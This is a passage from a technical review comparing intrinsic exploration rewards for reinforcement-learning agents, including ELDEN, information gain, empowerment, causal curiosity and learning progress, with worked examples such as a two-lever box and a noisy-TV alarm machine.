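Zhao and colleagues compared their agent with agents that modeled the world in other ways. In *ELDEN*, Hu, Stone and colleagues (2023) instead compared exploration rewards directly. In their example, a robot has to put a meatball in a pot and cook it on a stove. If the robot is rewarded for prediction error, the gap between what its model predicted and what happened, it will keep rolling the meatball around the pot because the meatball's path is hard to predict.

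Another possible reward is empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes. Empowerment would encourage the robot to keep holding the pot with the meatball inside, because putting the pot on the stove means giving up control of both. Neither reward gives the robot much reason to find out that the stove heats the meatball.

ELDEN (Exploration via Local Dependencies) rewards an agent for uncertainty about whether one object affects another, but not about how. For example, once a robot is sure that moving a pot moves a meatball, it gets no more reward for that link, even if it still cannot predict where the meatball will roll.

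These links are local, which means that they can exist in one state and not in another. The stove affects the meatball only when it is on and the pot is standing on it. To detect a link, the program asks whether object j would have behaved differently but for the state of object i. A neural network predicts what will happen next, and the program counts a link from i to j as present if

|∂p(s′ⱼ) / ∂sᵢ| ≥ ε

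Here sᵢ is the current state of object i, and p(s′ⱼ) is the probability the network gave to what object j did next. The derivative measures how much that probability would change if object i's state were slightly different. In the task experiments, the threshold ε was 0.0003.

Some states cannot change by small amounts, such as a refrigerator door in one of the tests, which is either open or closed. The program therefore blends pairs of recorded examples to create artificial states in between. It also penalizes large derivatives during training, so that the network doesn't rely on objects it doesn't need for its predictions.

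But-for tests are known to fail when two causes are each enough on their own. Suppose that in the two-lever box, lowering either lever turns on the light, and both are down. Raising either one alone would leave the light on, so by this test, neither lever affects the light. An agent using this test could discover the links only in states where at most one lever is down.

### Variance in place of entropy

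ELDEN trains five networks, and each one classifies every possible link as present or absent. The reward is the variance of the five classifications, averaged over all the links. If a share p of the networks detects a link, the variance for that link is p(1 − p). The table compares this variance with the entropy of the same split.

| Networks that detect the link | Variance | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
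| None or all five | 0 | 0 bits |
| One or four | 0.16 | 0.72 bits |
| Two or three | 0.24 | 0.97 bits |

Both measures are zero when the networks agree and rise as the split becomes more even. If the reward is variance, the agent gets 1.5 times as much for a link that splits the networks three to two as for one that splits them four to one. If the reward is entropy, it gets 1.3 times as much. So replacing one measure with the other would probably change little.

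The source of p matters more. In Zhao and colleagues' agent, p is the output of one decoder and may stay near 0.5 just because that decoder has had little training. In ELDEN, p is the share of its five networks that agree, so the agent gets no reward for investigating a mistake that all five make.

Both agents earn a reward for the level of entropy, or something close to it, not for reducing entropy. Hu and colleagues rely on the reward ending as the networks train on what the agent has seen and come to agree.

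### How well ELDEN found the links

Hu and colleagues first tested link detection separately from exploration. A scripted agent collected 500,000 steps of experience in each of three environments, making sure that every kind of interaction occurred. After training, the researchers compared the links the program detected in 50 new episodes with the true links from the simulator. At most 3% of object pairs were interacting at any moment.

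The main competing method, pCMI, tests whether object i affects object j by comparing predictions made with and without information about i. The table shows two standard metrics. ROC AUC is the probability that a real link gets a higher score than a pair with no link, so guessing gives 0.5. F1 combines the share of detected links that are real with the share of real links detected, and a perfect method gets 1.

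| Environment | ROC AUC, ELDEN | ROC AUC, pCMI | F1, ELDEN | F1, pCMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thawing | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| CarWash | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Kitchen | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.28 |

Hu and colleagues write that ELDEN correctly identifies local dependencies in all domains. That claim is somewhat too strong, because an F1 of 0.25 could mean, for example, that three in four detections are false and that the method misses three in four real links. ELDEN's clearer advantage over pCMI is that it needs less computation. With N objects, pCMI takes N times as much, because it makes a separate prediction with each object left out.

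Both of ELDEN's additions to the basic derivative were important. On CarWash, removing the penalty on derivatives lowered the ROC AUC from 0.78 to 0.54, and removing the blended examples as well lowered it to 0.44, which is worse than random guessing.

### Four tasks with a reward only at the end

In the exploration tests, the agent received a task reward only for completing the whole task. Hu and colleagues supplied basic skills, such as going to an object or picking it up, so the agent had to discover which skills to use and in what order. They ran each method three times on each task. Apart from an agent with no exploration reward, the rivals were:

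- an agent rewarded for prediction error
- an agent rewarded for ensemble disagreement about what would happen next
- an agent rewarded for the number of objects that its action affected, a form of empowerment

| Task | What the agent had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Thawing | Take a frozen fish out of a refrigerator and put it in a sink | ELDEN succeeded, but the agent rewarded for prediction error learned faster |
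| CarWash | Soak a rag, clean a car with it, then clean the rag with soap in a bucket | Only ELDEN succeeded |
| 2D Minecraft | Make a rope, a bridge and two pickaxes to reach and collect a gem | Only ELDEN succeeded |
| Kitchen | Melt butter in a pot on a stove, cook a meatball in it, then turn off the stove | Only ELDEN succeeded |

The most informative comparison is with ensemble disagreement, which rewards an agent when several networks' predictions of the next state differ. The other agent was rewarded when the networks' predictions of which objects affect which differed. On three tasks, only the reward for uncertainty about links led to success. This is better evidence than Zhao and colleagues' ablation that focusing the reward on causal links helps.

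The detection method seems to matter less. In the kitchen, an agent that used pCMI instead of ELDEN's derivatives detected the links poorly but still learned the task, so the advantage there did not depend on the derivatives.

The main weakness of the experiment is the small number of runs. Hu and colleagues report that on the harder tasks, two of the three ELDEN runs eventually succeeded most of the time, while the third never found a good policy. They name three tasks but then write "both", so this may apply to only two of them. If two methods get three runs each and two of the six runs succeed, both successes will belong to a given method one time in five by chance alone. Chance is less likely to make ELDEN the only method to succeed on three tasks, against four rivals each time.

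ELDEN also needed careful tuning. On CarWash, a badly chosen threshold for detecting links could make it fail completely. Its reward worked with a weight β between 1 and 10 but not with 0.1 or 100. At 0.1, the intrinsic reward totaled only about 0.03 per episode, too little to learn from. The reward is small because it averages over all links, most of which are settled. With 100 possible links, a three-to-two split on one link adds only 0.0024.

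In the kitchen, ELDEN failed unless the networks trained more often on the events they had predicted worst. Some interactions, such as frying the meatball in butter, happened so rarely at first that the networks would otherwise have been slow to learn them. So the agent still depended on prediction error, although prediction error earned it no reward.

Hu and colleagues expected ELDEN to do less well when a task requires precise control rather than new interactions. They tested this in an empty room where the agent had to reach a particular spot. All the agents they tried eventually succeeded, but the one rewarded for prediction error learned faster than ELDEN, and the one with no exploration reward was slowest. They suggest combining ELDEN's reward with the reward for prediction error.

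### Choosing the plan that should leave the least doubt

Annabi (2022), in *Intrinsically Motivated Learning of Causal World Models*, came closer to rewarding a reduction in uncertainty. Annabi's agent stores a probability for each possible link and imagines what it would learn from a plan before carrying it out:

1. It draws several possible causal graphs, in proportion to its current beliefs.
2. For each candidate plan, it predicts what would happen under each graph.
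3. It treats each graph's predictions as if they were real data and works out how the other graphs' errors would change its link probabilities.
4. It scores the plan by the resulting probabilities and carries out a plan with a high score.

Annabi calls one of the two scores "ambiguity". If p′ is the probability of a link after the imagined learning, the score is the average over all links of

p′ · log p′ + (1 − p′) · log(1 − p′)

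Annabi describes this as the average entropy, but the formula lacks the minus sign used to define entropy, so it gives the negative of the average entropy. That is the right sign here, because a plan then scores higher if it is expected to leave the agent more certain.

As in Murphy's method, minimizing expected uncertainty amounts to maximizing expected information gain, but here uncertainty is the sum of the individual links' entropies. The equivalence is only approximate here because the agent updates its probabilities by making small adjustments to a neural network instead of using Bayes' rule.

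The other score is the total size of the imagined changes to the agent's beliefs, which Annabi treats as a form of learning progress.

In the test, the agent moved around a grid. When it entered a healing area, it turned green, and being green improved its health. The agent first learned about movement and color through random actions. Annabi then added health to the variables the agent could see and set the probability of every new link to 0.5. Of these links, only the one from color to health was real.

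Over 100 runs, agents using either score became confident of that link within about ten episodes, while agents that acted at random took longer. The random agents seldom reached the healing area, which could be several steps away, and had little evidence about the link until they did. An agent that simply preferred unfamiliar places might also have reached it quickly, but Annabi did not test one. The two scores did about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that rewarding agents for reducing ambiguity works better than rewarding them for large changes in their beliefs. Annabi describes the evaluation as simplistic.

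### Paying for changes in the inferred graph

In *Incentivizing Exploration With Causal Curiosity as Intrinsic Motivation* (Aoun Durand, Joffily and Khamassi, 2024), the agent infers a single causal graph from all its data after every step, without using probabilities. The intrinsic reward is the distance between the new graph and the previous one. The experiments used the Hamming distance, which counts the places where the two graphs differ.

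The agent learns separate values for the task reward and the intrinsic reward. To choose actions, it adds the two values, giving the intrinsic one a weight that shrinks over time.

This reward can miss real learning. An agent might gather evidence that raises its confidence in an arrow from 60% to 99%, but it earns nothing if the inferred graph already contained the arrow. The agent can also earn rewards from noise. If an arrow appears, disappears and reappears as the data fluctuate, the agent earns a reward each time. Aoun Durand and colleagues argue that the reward fades to zero in the long run, assuming that the inference method settles on the true graph.

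They tested the agent on blackjack, with ten runs per method. The table shows the average reward per game.

| Agent | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Random play | −0.40 |
| Q-learning | −0.16 |
| Q-learning with the causal reward | −0.14 |

Aoun Durand and colleagues report that the causal agent improved on ordinary Q-learning by 2.19% and on random play by 25.03%, while Q-learning improved on random play by 22.84%. Because 2.19 and 22.84 add up to 25.03, these figures seem to be differences in average reward multiplied by 100. If so, the causal agent lost about 0.02 of a bet less per game than ordinary Q-learning. The difference was statistically significant, but the two agents performed about equally well after roughly 30,000 episodes.

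Blackjack is a strange choice for this test because it has little causal structure to discover. The player mostly decides whether to take another card, and the cards are random. The causal reward may have helped just by making the agent try more actions early on. Comparing it with an ordinary exploration bonus would have helped test this.

The second test was more suitable. X affected Y, both affected Z, and the agent could set any of the three variables to 1 or −1. The changes in the inferred graph shrank towards zero over time, which shows that the graph became stable but not that it was correct.

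The noise in this test was also large, with a mean of 0 and apparently a variance of 100. If X affected Y with a strength of 1, changing X from −1 to 1 would raise Y by 2, a fifth of the noise's standard deviation. Noise may therefore have caused many of the early changes in the graph and the rewards for them. Aoun Durand and colleagues suggest replacing the reward with the score that Zemplenyi and Miller use to choose experiments, which estimates how much an intervention should reduce entropy.

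### Rewards with similar names

Aoun Durand and colleagues call their reward "causal curiosity", and Annabi uses the same term for the two scores. Sontakke and colleagues (2021) had already introduced the term for a different reward, which an agent earns for finding sequences of actions that make the resulting behavior easier to sort into categories. For example, a robot that tries to lift several blocks could sort them into heavy and light by how they move.

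This helps the agent discover which properties of objects make a difference, such as weight. But Aoun Durand and colleagues point out that the agent does not maintain a causal graph, so its reward cannot depend on how uncertain it is about particular causal links.

The Causal Action Influence Score has a similarly confusing name. Xu and Triesch (2025) developed it in *From Kicking To Causality* to simulate how infants discover that their actions have effects. The reward is the Wasserstein distance between the distribution of outcomes the agent expects after a particular action and the distribution it expects in general. This distance measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Comparing the two distributions isolates the effect of the action from other things that happen in the environment.

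An agent can keep earning this reward after it has learned everything about an action. Suppose it pulls a lever half the time, and each pull turns on a light that is otherwise off. The light is on half the time overall but always on after a pull. If "off" counts as 0 and "on" as 1, the distance between these two distributions is 0.5, and the agent earns 0.5 for every pull, however well it knows the lever. It earns nothing for pulling a lever that it expects to have no effect, even if it is very unsure.

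The two-lever box shows how these rewards differ. In the first column of results, the agent has only pulled both levers together, and it does so again. In the second, it has solved the box and pulls a lever it has already identified as working.

| Reward | Pulling both levers again, box unsolved | Pulling a lever known to work |
|---|---|---|
| Summed entropy of the arrows (Zhao and colleagues) | 1.62 bits | 0 |
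| Variance across networks (Hu and colleagues) | positive if the networks disagree | 0 if the networks agree |
| Certainty expected after a plan (Annabi) | lower than for pulling one lever | the same as for any other action |
| Change in the inferred graph (Aoun Durand and colleagues) | 0 if the graph stays the same | 0 if the graph stays the same |
| Influence of the action (Xu and Triesch) | positive | positive |

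Of these five, only Annabi's score favors pulling just one lever before the agent has tried it. An agent with Aoun Durand and colleagues' reward would have to pull just one lever by chance before it could learn that doing so changes the graph.

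## When does a reward for information lead to good exploration, and when does it fail?

An agent can explore badly because its reward favors the wrong behavior, or because it learns poorly from a good reward. Experiments like those with ELDEN test the reward and the learning together. Viteri and colleagues separate them by working out what an agent would do if it maximized its intrinsic reward perfectly, then checking whether another policy would gather better evidence.

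### Comparing explorers by their records

"Better evidence" needs a definition that doesn't favor one of the rewards. Viteri and colleagues base theirs on records. Suppose agents A and B explore identical copies of an unknown machine, and each writes down everything it does and sees. A statistician gets A's record and tries to produce the kind of record that B would have written. The statistician may use random numbers and let A run for as long as necessary, but doesn't know which of the possible machines the agents are exploring.

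If the statistician can use A's record to match the probabilities of B's possible records arbitrarily closely, whichever machine it is, then A explored at least as well as B. If nobody could also match A's probabilities using B's record, A explored strictly better. An agent gets no credit for watching noise with known odds, because the statistician can generate such noise without the agent's help.

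If someone uses a simulated record with an error of at most ε to make a decision with a payoff between 0 and 1, their average payoff will be at most ε lower than if they had used the real record.

### An alarm that may never ring

The main example is a machine with an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. At the start, the agent chooses between two permanent modes. In inspection mode, the machine reports whether the alarm will ever ring, and then its display goes dark. In play mode, the machine gives no report, but its display keeps responding to the agent's button presses with digits and random colors. The agent already knows the odds of each color. It can hear the alarm in both modes.

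Inspecting is strictly better than playing. The statistician can copy when the alarm rang or stayed silent from an inspecting agent's record and fill in the display with random numbers. The statistician cannot recover the report from a playing agent's record, because any period of silence fits both an alarm that never rings and one that rings later. The statistician can only guess, which gives an error of 1/2. If an agent inspects with probability s, the error is (1 − s)/2.

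| What the agent earns reward for | How it totals the reward | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Rare observations, by a count | over 64 steps or more | play |
| Observations it found improbable | with any discount | play |
| Empowerment | with any discount, or as an average per step | play |
| Information gain | with any discount, or over a fixed number of steps | inspect |
| Information gain | over an endless run, without a discount | either |

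An agent rewarded for improbable observations earns 2 bits at the first step in either mode, because both modes produce one of four equally likely labels. In inspection mode, one of those bits answers a real question, but this doesn't increase the reward. Afterwards, the agent earns another bit each time a live display shows a random color and nothing from a dark display, so this reward favors play. Empowerment also favors play, because the agent can control the digit on a live display. A count-based reward favors play too, because a dark display keeps giving the same observation.

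Information gain depends on the agent's starting beliefs. Viteri and colleagues give probability 1/2 to an alarm that never rings, 1/4 to the shortest delay, 1/8 to the next and so on, so the agent starts with 2 bits of entropy. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, inspecting is worth about 1.68 bits and playing about 1.27. Without a discount, both are worth 2 bits, because an agent that plays and only listens will eventually hear the alarm or become almost certain it will never ring.

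How much this tie matters depends on how far the designer trusts the starting beliefs. The test measures a policy's error in the worst case, and however long a playing agent listens, its near-certainty is wrong for some longer delay. Viteri and colleagues also prove that the problem disappears if the error is instead averaged over the starting beliefs. By that standard, a playing agent's record is eventually as good as an inspecting agent's.

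### Three bits in stages or four at once

Some rewards for changes in belief can be higher when the agent learns less. In the second example, the unknown is a string of four random bits. One action reveals all four at once. The other reveals the first three, one per step, and makes the fourth impossible to learn. The table gives the undiscounted total rewards.

| Reward for each change in belief | All four bits at once | Three bits in stages |
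|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Sum of squared changes in probability | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Sum of absolute changes in probability | 1.88 | 3 |
| Sum of squared changes in the square roots of the probabilities | 1.5 | 1.76 |

Both of the last two rewards favor the worse action, even with a discount of 0.9 or higher. When the reward is the absolute change, the answer to a fair yes-or-no question is worth 1 however many strings remain, because it removes a total probability of 1/2 from the strings it rules out and adds 1/2 to the others. A single update is always worth less than 2, even if it settles everything, so an agent gets more reward from many small discoveries than from one big one. But both rewards favor inspecting in the alarm example, so a designer who tested them only there would not notice the flaw.

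### When the guarantee holds

Viteri and colleagues prove that undiscounted information gain always favors better exploration under these conditions:

- There are finitely many possible worlds, actions and observations.
- The agent gives every possible world a probability above zero at the start.
- The agent updates its beliefs exactly by Bayes' rule.

Under these conditions, if one policy explores strictly better than another, it has a strictly higher expected total reward. If some available policy can stand in for every other, only such policies have the highest expected total. The theorem also covers squared changes in probability, and any other reward whose expected total is the expected rise in a continuous, strictly convex score of the agent's beliefs. A score is strictly convex if a mixture of two different beliefs always scores lower than the average of their scores.

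Having finitely many worlds matters because the average error then limits the error in each world. If every world has a probability of at least a, an average error of ε means an error of at most ε/a in any one world. For the two-lever box, which has four explanations with probability 1/4 each, an average error of 1% means an error of at most 4% for any one wiring. The alarm has infinitely many possible delays with ever smaller probabilities, so there is no such limit.

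Sometimes no policy can explore completely. Suppose there are two unknown bits, and the agent can read either one but then never sees anything else. If it reads the first with probability s, the errors for the two bits are (1 − s)/2 and s/2, so at least one is 1/4 or more. No policy is strictly better than another here, and a reward can only determine which bit the agent gives up.

Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that rises with every strict improvement, even with infinitely many worlds. The score is 1 minus a weighted sum of the errors in reproducing other possible experiments. But no general algorithm can compute it. They tested short-term versions on 22 small sets of worlds by choosing three-step policies and measuring how well the resulting records could reproduce four-step experiments. A version that minimized the average error did better than the reward for squared changes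 in 18 sets, tied in two and did worse in two. This is weak evidence for replacing information gain, because they designed the comparison after inspecting these cases and an earlier version of the score had no wins in its benchmark.

### Noise mistaken for ignorance

The live display is an example of the noisy-television problem, in which an agent keeps watching random static because it can never predict the next picture. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, distinguish a television that is already on from one the agent can switch on with a remote control. The remote makes the problem worse because the agent can produce noise at any time.

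Rewarding rare states instead of prediction error does not solve the problem. In a test world where half of the cells produced random observations, *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) found that a bonus based on visit counts faded equally fast in learnable and unlearnable cells, so the agent kept spending much of its time in the random half. Another common reward, random network distillation, depends on how badly one network imitates another on the current observation. It failed the same way prediction error did when the networks were given the random pixels, because each visit produced a new picture.

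An agent rewarded for expected information gain ignores static only after it has learned the odds. For a coin whose bias could be anything, the first toss has an expected gain of about 0.28 bits and the hundredth about 0.007. If a screen has 10,000 pixels and the agent treats each as a separate coin of unknown bias, the hundredth picture still has an expected gain of about 70 bits, compared with 1 bit for pulling one lever on the box. The agent would learn something from the screen, but it would neglect the lever for a long time.

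Practical methods also have to estimate how much of the agent's uncertainty is noise. One approach predicts the size of the noise and subtracts it from the prediction error. According to Hou and colleagues, most methods need either strong assumptions about the states or a lot of data before they can filter noise reliably, and until then noise dominates exploration. Their method rewards learning progress instead.

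Tinker, Doya and Tani (2024), in *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise*, tested two curiosity rewards on a simulated duck that learned to find its way out of mazes. One rewarded prediction error. The other, hidden-state curiosity, rewarded how far each observation changed the agent's beliefs about its current situation, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. They tested each reward with and without an extra reward for varied actions, and also tested two types of agent without curiosity. There were 360 agents of each of the six types.

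In the first maze, an easy exit gave a reward of 1. A more distant exit, behind an obstacle, gave 0 or 10 with equal probability. In half of the tests, the walls near the easy exit changed color at random at every step. The researchers counted how often trained agents chose the better exit in their last ten episodes.

The changing colors significantly reduced success for both types of agent with prediction-error curiosity, and some of these agents circled in front of the walls. The colors did not significantly harm either type of agent with hidden-state curiosity. The second experiment used three mazes of increasing size. Noise harmed agents rewarded only for prediction error in all three mazes, and it harmed agents that were also rewarded for varied actions in two of them.

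But noise can still distract an agent driven by hidden-state curiosity. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, used essentially the same measure with Dreamer, a program that learns a compact description of what it sees. In a grid world with harmless walls that moved at random, the agent became fixated on the walls and rarely reached the goal during training.

The different results probably come from what each program had to represent. Tinker and colleagues trained their network to predict the next observation, with a penalty for changing its beliefs more than necessary. The current wall colors don't help predict the next ones, so the network could leave them out. Dreamer's description has to capture the current picture, including where the walls are. Each random movement therefore changes the agent's beliefs about its situation and earns a reward, even if the agent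 has nothing left to learn about how walls move. A reward for information about causes should depend on beliefs about the rules rather than the current state.

### How the surroundings change the ranking

An agent attracted to noise may still learn a good deal before it gets stuck. Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025), in *Merits of Curiosity*, simulated agents in randomly generated worlds to see how the best reward depends on the surroundings. Each world had 100 states, arranged as rooms and corridors. The agents started without knowing the layout, counted the results of their actions to estimate transition probabilities, and used these estimates to plan. The comparison included six rewards:

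- novelty, for reaching rarely visited states
- surprise, for transitions the agent thought improbable
- information gain, for the size of the change in its estimates
- empowerment, calculated from the agent's own estimates
- the maximum occupancy principle, for varied actions and outcomes
- successor-predecessor exploration, for states that are hard to reach from elsewhere

Gruaz and colleagues ran each agent for 2,000 steps in 50 worlds of each type and measured how many states the agent missed, how accurate its estimates were, and how evenly it spread its visits. The table shows how three special kinds of room affected the results.

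| Special room | What it does | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sink | 50 extra one-way connections lead into it | Novelty finds new states fastest; agents seeking information or surprise try every action and keep falling back into the sink |
| Source | 50 extra one-way connections lead out of it | Information gain and surprise produce more accurate estimates; novelty discourages the return visits needed to test every connection |
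| Stochastic | Actions lead to a random neighboring state | Agents seeking surprise stay there once they have learned the rest, so their visits become very uneven |

Surprise did nearly as well as information gain on the first two measures because an untried action is also surprising, so both rewards initially send an agent to much the same places. Under a random policy, the two rewards had a correlation of at least 0.87 while the agent was learning. Surprise-seekers went to the noisy room and stayed there only after they had learned enough about everything else. Seeking surprise does more harm in the alarm example because the first choice is permanent, so an agent that chooses the display can never learn the answer.

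Empowerment, by contrast, failed because it led the agent to avoid unfamiliar places. An agent that has never tried an action treats all possible results as equally likely, so it expects to have little control in places it doesn't know. Gruaz and colleagues point out that most earlier work on empowerment assumed the agent already knew the transition probabilities.

They then varied the layout, the number of rooms and the room sizes to make 135 more types of world, with 100 examples of each. On average, information gain was best for finding states and estimating probabilities, and novelty was best for visiting states evenly. An equal mixture of the two was close to the best on all three measures in nearly every type. The agents had perfect memories and planned efficiently, so a less capable learner may not benefit as much.

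### Links that no available action can test

An agent cannot remove uncertainty that comes from noise. It may also be unable to remove its uncertainty about a causal link if none of its actions can give it information about that link. For example, an agent that cannot set any variable may be unable to tell the chain, the reverse chain and the fork apart. If it were rewarded for the level of entropy, it would continue to receive reward just by watching. Its expected information gain is zero, so a reward for expected information gain would let it move on.

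A designer who prefers to reward the level can get a similar result by grouping explanations that no available action could separate, then measuring the entropy of the groups instead. This approach is suggested by Zemplenyi and Miller's grouping of graphs, which they used to score experiments.

For the three graphs, this entropy starts at 0 bits if the agent can set nothing and at 0.92 bits if it can set only X. After its experiment, an agent that can set only X may still have 1 bit of uncertainty about the graph, but it no longer earns a reward for that uncertainty.

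Ensembles need similar care. If the data contain no evidence about a causal link, training won't make the networks' predictions about it agree, so an agent could keep receiving ELDEN's reward for their disagreement.

What an agent can test also changes. An agent cannot test a locked box until it finds the key. If it plans to gain information, it will look for the key only if its model includes the possibility that the key exists and opens the box. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) point out in *Unintended Consequences* that an agent can also give up some immediate payoff for an action that it expects to be informative but that cannot tell it anything.

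### A true cause missing from the hypotheses

In Halpern and colleagues' model, an agent assigns probabilities to several causal models, chooses interventions and updates its beliefs based on the results. One of their examples is an imaginary tribe that prays before every dawn, certain that the sun would not rise otherwise. The sun always rises after they pray, so their evidence fits their belief. They could find out that they are wrong only by skipping a prayer. But because they are certain, the entropy of their beliefs is zero, so no reward based on their uncertainty would give them a reason to skip one.

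Their other main example is a colonial governor who pays a bounty for dead cobras. The governor has not considered that people might breed cobras to collect the bounty. When they do, and some of the snakes escape, the number of cobras rises, which the governor's model cannot explain. The governor is as certain as the tribe but discovers the mistake because the action that seems best also exposes it.

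An agent with wrong hypotheses may also never settle on one option. Suppose it believes that one of two options succeeds 75% of the time and the other 50%, but doesn't know which is which. In fact, both succeed 50% of the time. If it keeps choosing the right-hand option, the results convince it that the left-hand one is better. It then switches, and the new results convince it of the opposite. Halpern and colleagues show that such an agent alternates forever.

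This agent would keep earning a reward for Bayesian surprise. Each time its belief returns to even odds, its next try yields about 0.03 bits of surprise if it succeeds and 0.08 if it fails. With a reward for entropy reduction, the rewards from the same changes in belief would cancel out.

A partial remedy is to keep some probability for "something else". In the two-lever box, suppose the agent gives 5% to a catch-all explanation, under which the light is on half the time whatever the agent does, and the other four explanations share the remaining 95%. The light actually runs on a timer, and as before it is on when the agent pulls A alone and off when it pulls B alone. After these two pulls, the agent gives 95% to "A alone works the light" and still gives 5% to the catch-all, so it has 0.29 bits of uncertainty instead of none. Pulling A again has an expected gain of about 0.12 bits. If the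 light stays off this time, that rules out "A alone" and leaves only the catch-all.

The catch-all tells the agent that something is wrong but not what. It also has to predict something, and a designer may not know what an unknown cause would do. Halpern and colleagues avoid this by giving each action a a probability ξ(a) of producing a result the agent can't foresee, and giving such a discovery a value v*. The value of the action is then

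ξ(a) · v* + (1 − ξ(a)) · (the value the agent would otherwise expect)

This may not be enough to change behavior. Suppose each sunrise is worth 9 to the tribe, as in the paper, and they discount by 0.9 per day. Praying every day is then worth 90. They expect to lose a sunrise if they skip one prayer, which would reduce the total to 81. If they think there is a 10% chance that skipping a prayer will reveal something unforeseen, they should try it only if v* is more than 171. The designer has to choose both the probability and v*, and the agent's existing evidence can't show whether they are right.

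### Tests that take two steps

Some tests need preparation that reveals nothing by itself, so a greedy agent has no reason to start. Opening the cupboard that hides the two-lever box is one example. The same problem arises if a lever works only after the agent has turned a key, and turning the key has no visible effect. Either action alone has an expected gain of zero, but together they can show whether the lever works.

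An agent that acts at random soon solves a two-step test but not a long one. With four possible actions at each step, it has about one chance in a thousand of making five specific moves in a row. This is why only planning helped in Little and Sommer's mazes.

Discounting can make an agent choose a small, early gain in information over a larger, later one. Suppose a box holds two unknown bits. A quick look reveals one bit and then seals the box, whereas waiting ten steps reveals both. With γ = 0.9, the quick look is worth 1 bit and waiting is worth about 0.7, so even a perfect planner takes the quick look and learns less than it could. With γ = 0.99, waiting is worth about 1.8 bits, so the agent waits. Removing the discount, as Viteri and colleagues' theorem does, would also solve this problem but would bring back the tie on the alarm. A discount factor close to 1 gives the right choice in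 both examples.

### Uncertain links that don't matter

An agent can choose an informative test, carry it out well and learn something useless. Suppose it can either study the two-lever box, which has 2 bits of uncertainty and controls a light that nobody needs, or find out which of two doors hides food, which has only 1 bit. If the food is worth 10 points and looking subtracts 1 point, the agent expects 9 points if it looks first and 5 if it guesses. An agent rewarded only for information gain would study the box, even though only learning about the doors would help it.

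An agent that knows its task can value information by how much it would improve the agent's decisions. In the basic version of Halpern and colleagues' model, an action's value is its immediate payoff plus the discounted value of choosing again with updated beliefs. Information then has value only if it could lead to a better choice, so the agent would ignore the light. Computing an action's value this way requires planning over every possible future belief, which is at least as hard as planning for information. Rewarding information only about a chosen question, as Toth and colleagues do, takes less computation.

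But an agent that does not yet know its task cannot tell which links are useless. Gruaz and colleagues tested this by placing a task reward in their worlds under three conditions:

| When the task reward appeared | Best single intrinsic reward |
|---|---|
| At the start, in an unknown place | information gain |
| After 2,000 steps, with its place announced | information gain |
| After 2,000 steps, without an announcement | novelty |

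In the second condition, agents that had sought information could use their more accurate estimates to plan a route. In the third, the reward could be anywhere, so agents benefited from still visiting every part of the world. By then, information-seekers had learned most of what they could, and their behavior was becoming random. A mixture of three parts information gain to one part novelty came close to the best result in all three conditions.

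A reward for information also ignores the danger of a test. Mantiuk and colleagues put an agent that counted transitions into a grid with solid floor, slippery ice and deadly lava. They compared rewards for novelty, information gain, empowerment and combinations of the last two, running each five times for 10,000 steps. The agent rewarded for information gain discovered the most states, but it often died because it kept testing the ice and slid into the lava. The agent rewarded for empowerment never left its starting place.

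Mantiuk and colleagues attribute the deaths to the agent's failure to recognize that ice is inherently random. This may be only part of the explanation, because an action with several possible results takes more tries to learn than an action with only one. Even an agent that perfectly distinguished randomness from its own ignorance would have some reason to test the ice. If information is its only reward, it also has no reason to stay alive except to learn more.

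When they summed the rewards for information gain and empowerment, the agent still explored most of the grid and discovered more states per death. It tested the ice but avoided it after learning that it could not control where it slid. The combination helped the Dreamer agent less, which had to learn its own description of the grid from images.

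## How does it compare with rewarding learning progress?

To compute expected information gain, an agent needs a set of rival hypotheses, or an ensemble of networks to stand in for them. A reward for learning progress needs only a record of the agent's prediction errors, because the reward is how much those errors have shrunk over time.

Suppose the agent has tried an activity 2w times, with errors e₁, e₂ and so on. Its learning progress is the average error in the earlier window minus the average error in the recent one:

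LP = (e₁ + … + e_w) / w − (e_w+1 + … + e_2w) / w

The windows slide forward with each new try. If the average error falls from 0.4 in the earlier window to 0.1 in the later one, learning progress is 0.3. An agent that has mastered the activity makes small errors in both windows, and an agent watching static makes large errors in both, so neither earns a reward.

### Practicing whatever improves fastest

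*Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning* (Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes, 2016) traces the reward for learning progress to work by Schmidhuber in 1991 and by Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner in 2007. Psychologists had long suggested that people prefer things of intermediate novelty, but "intermediate" is hard to define, and most novel or complex things contain no pattern that a learner can use. An agent rewarded for learning progress ends up choosing activities of intermediate difficulty without having to measure difficulty.

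However, an agent that keeps a single record of its errors can earn rewards without learning. *Exploration and Exploitation in Visuomotor Prediction of Autonomous Agents* (2013) describes how an agent can do this by alternating between a hard situation and an easy one. Its errors rise in the first and drop in the second, and the drop looks like learning. Keeping a separate record for each activity fixes this, because the agent then compares its present errors with earlier errors at the same activity.

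The 2007 work did this with a four-legged robot on a baby's play mat. The robot could turn its head, bite, rock a leg and make sounds. Around it were a toy elephant, a hanging toy and a second robot that imitated its sounds. The program worked as follows:

1. One module predicted what the robot would sense after each movement.
2. A second module divided the possible situations and movements into regions, choosing divisions that separated what was easy to learn from what was not.
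3. The second module also tracked how quickly the prediction errors were falling in each region.
4. The robot usually picked a movement from the region with the fastest improvement, but sometimes picked from another, in case progress had become possible there.

The robot began with random movements, then tried various actions on the objects, and finally concentrated on the actions that suited each object, such as biting the elephant. Nobody programmed this order. It arises because an activity stops earning reward once the agent's errors level off, and the agent then moves to the activity where its errors are falling fastest. Some runs went through the stages in a different order.

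After each movement, the play mat returned to a resting position, so the robot never had to plan a route to an activity. Oudeyer and colleagues cite a later model by Lopes and others (2012) that plans for long-term learning progress in a changing environment. The method estimates progress from the accuracy of the agent's model, according to *An Experimental Design Perspective on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

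### Looking back instead of ahead

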